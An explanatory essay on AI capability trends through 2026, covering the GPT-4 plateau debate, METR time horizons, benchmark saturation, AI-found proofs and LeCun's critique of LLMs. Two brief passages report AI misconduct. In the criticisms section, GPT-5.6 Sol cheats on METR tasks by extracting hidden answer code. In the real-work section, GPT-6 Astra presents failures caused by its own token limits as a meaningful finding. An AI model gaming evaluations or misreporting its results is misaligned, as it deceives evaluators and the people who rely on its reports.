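The forecasters had real evidence. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, a gain of about 7 points. Almost a year after GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6, less than a point higher. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the two were practically tied. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only 128.3 in May 2024.

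However, a cluster of rivals near GPT-4 doesn't show whether capability had reached a limit. Most of them had started behind, and catching up takes time even if no limit exists. They also hadn't scaled much further than GPT-4. By the published Chinchilla fit, even Gemini Ultra's compute, 2.4 times GPT-4's, would lower the reducible loss by only about an eighth. So someone who believed in scaling laws had no reason to expect a large jump that year either.

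OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the model was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above GPT-4. That was a bigger step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it is hard to call this a plateau. Size can't account for all 11 points, though, since OpenAI also had two years to improve its data and methods. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment mainly because RL and longer reasoning had turned out to be a cheaper way to get a better model. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier.

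### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

If GPT-5 had continued the hundredfold increases in compute between earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP. It used less than GPT-4.5, which many people took as further proof that scaling was over.

Transformer gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in the same period would have taken about 800,000 chips, more than OpenAI owned. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic.

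Reinforcement learning (RL) also gave OpenAI a cheaper option. It could release a better reasoning model in the summer of 2025 or wait perhaps another year for a much larger model, and its competitors weren't waiting. xAI stayed closer to the old approach with an enormous training run for Grok 4. The model scored 147.4 on the index, slightly below GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI's methods were less efficient, in which case the extra compute only made up for that inefficiency.

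GPT-5's smaller pretraining run is therefore weak evidence that larger runs don't work. You's forecast was that nobody would complete a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP until 2027.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, improved only modestly on recent models. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump, even though developers had greatly increased RL. Each step looked small because releases were frequent. GPT-5 scored only about 3 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but 24 points more than GPT-4, which is the comparison Gates made.

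### How a maximum score creates a false plateau

Progress after GPT-4 looks like a plateau on MMLU but not on Epoch AI's index, which includes harder tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years the usual way to compare language models. GPT-3 scored 44% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and o1 scored about 92% at the end of 2024. Models gained 42 points in about three years and then only about 6 in almost two. On Epoch AI's index, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was more than twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

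The cause is the test's maximum score. A standard formula for exams gives a test-taker of ability $\theta$ the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

of answering a question of difficulty $b$ correctly. Suppose a series of models improves by exactly one unit of ability every year, and takes an easy test with $b=0$ and a hard one with $b=5$.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
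|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard test | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone who looked only at the easy test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by year 4, while someone who looked only at the hard test would think it was accelerating.

MMLU's practical maximum is also below 100%, because some questions make no sense or have wrong official answers. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error. If models always miss those, GPT-4's mistakes on the remaining questions amount to about 7% of MMLU, and o1's to about 1.5%. That would be a reduction of almost four fifths, although the overall score rose only from 86% to 92%.

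The usual solution is a harder test, but hard tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids a fixed maximum by expressing ability as a length of time. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method, which works like this:

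1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that range from seconds to many hours of work.
2. People with the relevant expertise attempt them. A task's length is the average time of those who succeed, or an estimate if METR has no measured time.
3. Each model attempts every task, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
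5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length for a person, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off. With $\beta=1$, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks in METR's set that take people four hours. The model itself may finish them in minutes, and other kinds of work may be harder for it.

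On the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, horizons and Epoch AI's index rose as follows:

| Model | Release | Epoch AI's index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
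| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 5.3 hours |

Both measures were almost flat between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the period from which Gates and Marcus drew their evidence.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It acknowledged that only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just 5 of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Running out of questions on MMLU had made progress look slower than it was, but running out of hard tasks mainly made METR's estimates very imprecise.

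### METR's update of November 2026

METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

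Compared with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, the increase is

$$\frac{27\times60}{3.5}\approx 463\approx2^{8.9},$$

or almost nine doublings in 44 months. That averages one every five months. The average is slower than the current rate because growth was slower at first. The first four doublings, to about an hour, took two years, and nearly five more followed in the next 20 months.

The calculation is only approximate because it joins results from two different task sets. When METR last changed its tasks, the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's rose from about 26 to 61, which added more than one doubling. But even if the whole comparison were wrong by a factor of ten, more than five doublings would remain, which is too much growth to be a plateau.

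In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to the original prediction, but the tasks had changed, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Performance had still improved somewhat, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such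 as Claude Opus 5.5. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. No program can score the results, which also makes RL harder to apply.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Models passed GPT-4 long ago, but progress could still be slowing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

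The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. Two others were a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a line that could bend once. The other five curved upward at different rates, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

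A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its error over the next six months, added one more data point, and repeated.

On the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Some of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so the study couldn't determine the exact rate of growth. It also couldn't separate the causes, because developers increased RL, inference compute and written reasoning at about the same time. In separate work, Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, the month when Marcus wrote about diminishing returns.

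WeirdML scores rose steadily, with no acceleration or plateau, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. The study had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have made a special effort in both, and computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's results on judgment are a good reason to take this warning seriously.

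### Criticisms of the METR graph

METR's graph has attracted a lot of criticism because it is so influential. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, objects to people posting the graph, which covers software tasks, as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The graph can't support that conclusion by itself, and METR's work on judgment is partly a response to the same problem.

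The most serious criticism is that horizons are much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how well models do the tasks that arise inside those companies. It compared the length of task that models completed 80% of the time with the length expected from METR's trend. The expected length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

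Naam's comparison has some weaknesses, several of which Naam discusses. The expected horizons are converted from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR, and the conversion adds another source of error. Anthropic's models may do better than OpenAI's and Google's, but Anthropic has published less, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some real requests may also be impossible. If a quarter of them were, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any length.

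Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The gap is a good reason not to treat "27 hours" as a measure of what a model can do in an office. It is much weaker evidence for a plateau at GPT-4, because GPT-4 would presumably also have done worse on messy work than on METR's tasks.

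Other critics have examined the statistics. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or from a guess. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) that errors in these times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they grow. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, however, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

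*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the nine doublings since GPT-4 fall within the easy range. Because those came first, correcting for difficulty makes recent progress look faster relative to earlier progress.

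Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. A model that cheats may still be very capable, but its score doesn't measure whether it could have done the task without cheating.

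*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a more general objection to graphs of AI progress. It argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, nobody can tell from scores alone whether AI is accelerating or slowing, and Epoch AI's finding is about its chosen scales rather than capability itself. Fithian's result shows that hours, though a natural unit of time, aren't an equally natural unit of difficulty. The plateau claim is easier to test because it only requires knowing whether later models are clearly better than GPT-4, which scores can show.

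### Which plateau claims have failed

Gates's forecast was wrong, and so is the plateau claim. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 on both Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks, and later models have gone much further. Stagnation in every field outside programming and mathematics would be surprising, although a defender of the claim could argue that the measurements mostly cover those two fields and so don't establish general progress. Epoch AI questioned whether other abilities had accelerated, not whether they had improved. Evidence from outside software, including tests on office work, is needed to determine how broad the gains are.

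A plateau limited to work that needs judgment is harder to rule out, because few people measured such work in 2023. METR's results on designing tests show improvement over the past year from a low level. They are weak evidence against a complete standstill, because they come from one task that METR's own staff had to score.

The reports of November 2024 were partly right. Larger pretraining runs were improving models less than developers had hoped, and developers moved much of their effort to RL and reasoning. GPT-4.5 is evidence against the claim that pretraining stopped helping altogether, though this is uncertain because it also used better data and methods. It is probably true that more pretraining was a poor use of money in 2024 and 2025, but it could become worthwhile again as chips get cheaper or RL yields less.

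LLMs may still level off at some higher point. Marcus's view that they lack genuine comprehension is compatible with any number of years of rising scores, as long as the missing ability eventually matters, so data through 2026 cannot refute it. But the forecast of a plateau becomes less informative each time a better model moves the expected plateau higher, unless its defenders name an ability that LLMs will continue to lack.

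## Where the AI systems of 2026 surpass experts and where they fall short

A model can be far better than GPT-4 and still do most jobs worse than a competent professional. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, yet none could reliably do the ordinary work of a small research organization. How close they are to superhuman general AI depends partly on why their abilities are so uneven.

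### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and the gaps between them look erratic. Mathematicians can still estimate how many primes lie below a given number, and a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 limits how wrong the estimate can be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate, the Riemann hypothesis implies

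$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}\qquad\text{for all }x\ge 2657.$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and by this formula the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Computers can confirm the bound for particular numbers, but a proof has to cover all of them. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine the error. If the hypothesis is true, all of these zeros lie on a single line, except for some that are easy to locate.

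Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that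 Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false result.

This establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why. Alpöge published no readable paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day (Torres, 2026, in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track).

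Alpöge and Claude found the proof together over months of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It isn't clear that Claude could have found the proof alone.

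Other results needed much less guidance. In September, an internal OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls it only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October, OpenAI released 377 more results, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt.

### Prime gaps, shortest paths and lattices

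Mathematicians have long suspected that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, like 101 and 103. For more than a decade, the best they could prove was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term that had gone unimproved for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

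AI has also overturned assumptions in computer science. The obvious methods for checking whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero take about $n^2$ steps, and those for finding the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places take about $n^3$. Computer scientists had assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and had relied on this to argue that many other problems were hard. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the paper, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

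The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even if each step took no longer than before. It matters for theory because it removes the basis for many arguments that other problems are hard.

A result of more practical interest came in November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that attacks a problem some newer encryption systems rely on. The problem is to find short distances between points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers chose it because they expected it to be too hard even for quantum computers, but the algorithm solves certain structured versions far faster than anyone had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's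 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

AI's contributions were much smaller in 2025, when Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Gómez-Serrano's view that an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

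### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%. The people who wrote these problems knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can solve problems that specialists can solve. Theorems that no one had proved before are better evidence that AI has surpassed specialists.

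ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Astra scored 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

The test conditions explain some of this gap. OpenAI ran Astra through its own software with two settings changed, and says the changes bring the test closer to real use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, this setup preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favorable conditions. A model that loses its reasoning after every move can hardly learn a game's rules, so the change could account for a good part of the difference between the models. The comparison with people is fairer, because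 people also remember their earlier reasoning.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He called this a step change in the ability to handle new environments. But MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team warned against treating the score as proof of general intelligence. The games are small and closed, and everything a player needs to know is on the screen.

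Models do worse in a longer game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI test based on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%. Top human players win an estimated 85%. In the sequel, which came out in 2026 and is less familiar to models, Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting and top players about 95%. Six months earlier, however, the best models had struggled to win at any difficulty.

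### Ordinary work at a research institute

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

The October round of the study used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch AI scored the work against a list of requirements that it would also apply to a person's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best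 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model.

A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the missing part may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but crammed too much into a graphic, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues say that any of the models' work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

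Eleven tasks at one organization are a small sample, and the scores may understate how fast models are improving. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. If researchers drop each task that models master, the average score can stay flat while AI takes over more of the job.

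People who work alongside the same models are often more impressed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model could do an AI engineer's job, including preparing data, monitoring training runs, and managing 20 to 50 other agents at once. This can be reconciled with Epoch AI's results because the testers chose their own projects and could step in when something went wrong. In Epoch AI's study, a mistake in the setup went straight into the final product.

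### Easy questions and difficult roads

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people but were built from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a question counted only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions, the average fell to 86%.

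The size of that drop is informative. If a model always missed the same 3% of questions and never any others, asking again would change nothing, and it would still score 97%. If instead it had a 3% chance of slipping on any question, it would answer five versions in a row correctly only

$$0.97^5\approx86\%$$

of the time. So the models' errors were at least partly a matter of chance or wording. They weren't spread evenly, though. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

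Driving shows a similar contrast between average performance and exceptions. Waymo compared more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars with the record of human drivers in comparable conditions, and found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nearly any licensed driver would have known to stop behind the police. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

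Waymo's cars run on systems it built for driving, so they provide little evidence about what enlarging an LLM can achieve. They are better evidence that a machine can be safer than people overall and still mishandle situations that people find easy.

### Why abilities are so uneven

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. If this explains why models are better at some tasks than others, they should be strongest at proofs and programs and weakest at design and judgment. They should also improve quickly at any task once someone invents a way to check it automatically. Much of the evidence fits these predictions. The models that Epoch AI tested did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results, and METR's tests of judgment showed the same pattern.

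Slay the Spire fits this explanation less well, since a program can easily tell who won. The explanation still holds if developers haven't trained much on that game, because a check only helps developers who use it. Differences in what developers train on would also help explain why models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check the answers in both fields, so something else must explain the difference between the two models, perhaps how much effort each company put into each field.

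Another explanation is that models lack information that people have. An employee has heard colleagues argue about what makes a good chart, and can see at a glance that one is too crowded. If so, models should do well on self-contained tasks and badly on real jobs, and better cameras, records and memory should close the gap. In its review of tests of economically valuable work, Epoch AI warned that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score suggests that people will delegate more work to AI but doesn't imply that AI can do a whole job.

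Poor perception explains most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, but missing information can't explain every failure at Epoch AI. Astra set the token limit itself and could see that 22% of the runs had returned nothing, but it still drew the wrong conclusion.

Models might also simply be unreliable at everything. A small chance of error at each step would matter little in a short answer and a great deal in a long project, whatever the subject. On this view, mathematics is an exception only because a proof checker catches the mistakes. Suppose a model writing 17 million lines of proof made one undetected error per million lines. The chance of finishing without any error would be

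$$e^{-17}\approx 4\times10^{-8},$$

or about one in 24 million. With a checker, the model can find each faulty line and rewrite it. Nobody can run a checker on a research plan.

If all failures were random, repeated attempts would fix nearly all of them. Results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, suggest otherwise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had the same chance on every task, four attempts would have solved

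$$1-(1-0.559)^4\approx96\%.$$

Most of Sol's failures were on tasks that it could rarely or never do. Astra, the newer model, solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. When both models had four attempts, Astra still led by more than 30 percentage points, so it had gained abilities that Sol lacked and wasn't only making fewer slips.

All three explanations are probably true of some failures, but the ability to check a model's work seems the most important. During training, checks show the model which attempts worked, and afterwards they catch the errors it still makes. Mathematics allows both kinds of check, while graphic design allows neither and also depends on vision, which would explain why models do worse at it than at number theory. Researchers could test this by giving models excellent automatic feedback on a task that requires judgment but little perception, such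 as planning experiments whose results are already known. If the models improved as quickly as they have in mathematics, that would mean the lack of checks had been the main obstacle.

### Which standards AI has met

AI is superhuman at many individual tasks. Mathematics is the most impressive case, because AI systems have found proofs that the best mathematicians had looked for and missed. That doesn't make AI better at every part of a mathematician's work. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search, and people still have to extract the ideas from the proof. These successes also don't settle whether a model could invent new axioms.

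Whether human-level AGI exists depends on the definition. The management scholar Ethan Mollick defines it as an AI that matches the majority of experts on the majority of intellectual work that people do on computers. After trying Claude Fable 5.2, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it "almost" meets this definition, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition is stricter than that of Genewein and colleagues in comparing AI with experts instead of the median person, but much easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

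Superhuman general AI doesn't exist yet. It would have to surpass the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the leading models fall short of an ordinary employee on a varied set of tasks at one institute. Even a perfect score on those tasks would show only that a model was good enough for the institute to hire.

The organizational standard requires AI to outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts at nearly everything. On the Riemann hypothesis, one mathematician working with a model outdid a whole field that had been trying for more than 160 years. No other field has seen a comparable result on most of its problems.

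## Abilities that scaling is said to be unable to supply

Further scaling may close the gaps between the models of 2026 and the best experts. Some critics think a few of those gaps will never close this way, because they come from a missing ability that scaling can't produce. If any of these critics is right, scaling alone won't produce superhuman AI. Some of them are already building the alternative they think will work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a podcast there was roughly a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer.

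### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, because he believes LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI. His best-known argument goes like this:

1. LLMs already train on nearly all the text that is publicly available.
2. A small child takes in as much data through the eyes alone.
3. The child's data show how objects move and what causes what, and text mostly leaves this out.
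4. So training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Yann LeCun's figures for comparing a large model's training text with a young child's visual input. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

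$$\text{Text: } (2\text{ to }3)\times10^{13}\times3 = (6\text{ to }9)\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

$$\text{Vision: } 16{,}000\times3{,}600\times(2\times10^{6})\approx1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Both totals are near 100 terabytes, but the match depends on rough assumptions. In March 2024, LeCun assumed that a model trains on 10 trillion two-byte tokens and that a child takes in 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The first premise is also doubtful, because Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, though much of that text is poor.

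Raw bytes are also a bad measure of useful information. The published formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, so a model that good could compress three-byte tokens more than eightfold. Visual data is repetitive too. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's figures, but learns almost nothing. Nobody knows how far the child's 100 terabytes would shrink if everything predictable were removed, so they could contain more or less useful information than a language model's training text.

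Children born blind miss almost all of the visual data counted in the second premise, yet they still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. This shows that the number of bytes reaching the eyes can't be what matters. It doesn't refute the view that a mind needs contact with the physical world, because blind children still have touch, hearing and movement. If the model and the child have received equal amounts of data, the amount can't explain the difference between them either, so the argument rests on the third premise.

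That premise has some support. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun points out that there are no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, no household robots, and no machine with the abilities of a house cat. Errors in visual perception also caused most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*.

LeCun's argument, even if it is sound, applies only to models trained on text alone, and models can also be trained on images and video. GPT-4 already accepted images, and a million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun needs a further reason to think that the same approach would fail with video.

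### Predicting a scene without its pixels

LeCun gives that reason in an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A model trained to minimize its average error on each pixel will predict a faint ball on both sides, even though the ball can only roll one way.

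LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called the encoder, $E$, turns each frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor $P$, takes the current representation and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next representation. In a simple version, training reduces

$$\lVert P(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

If someone drops a bottle, the encoder can keep the fact that the bottle falls and leave out where each droplet will land, which nobody could predict. But the prediction error would also be zero if the encoder gave the same output for every frame, a failure researchers call collapse. There are several ways to prevent it. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) requires the representations to spread out evenly in a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output can't do.

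A trained system of this kind is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. A robot can plan by trying many sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the one that ends closest to the goal. LeCun says that a pure LLM has no such search. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and select the best, but he considers this very primitive. This method has proved theorems that mathematicians couldn't, so even primitive search can do more than one might expect, at least where a program can check the result.

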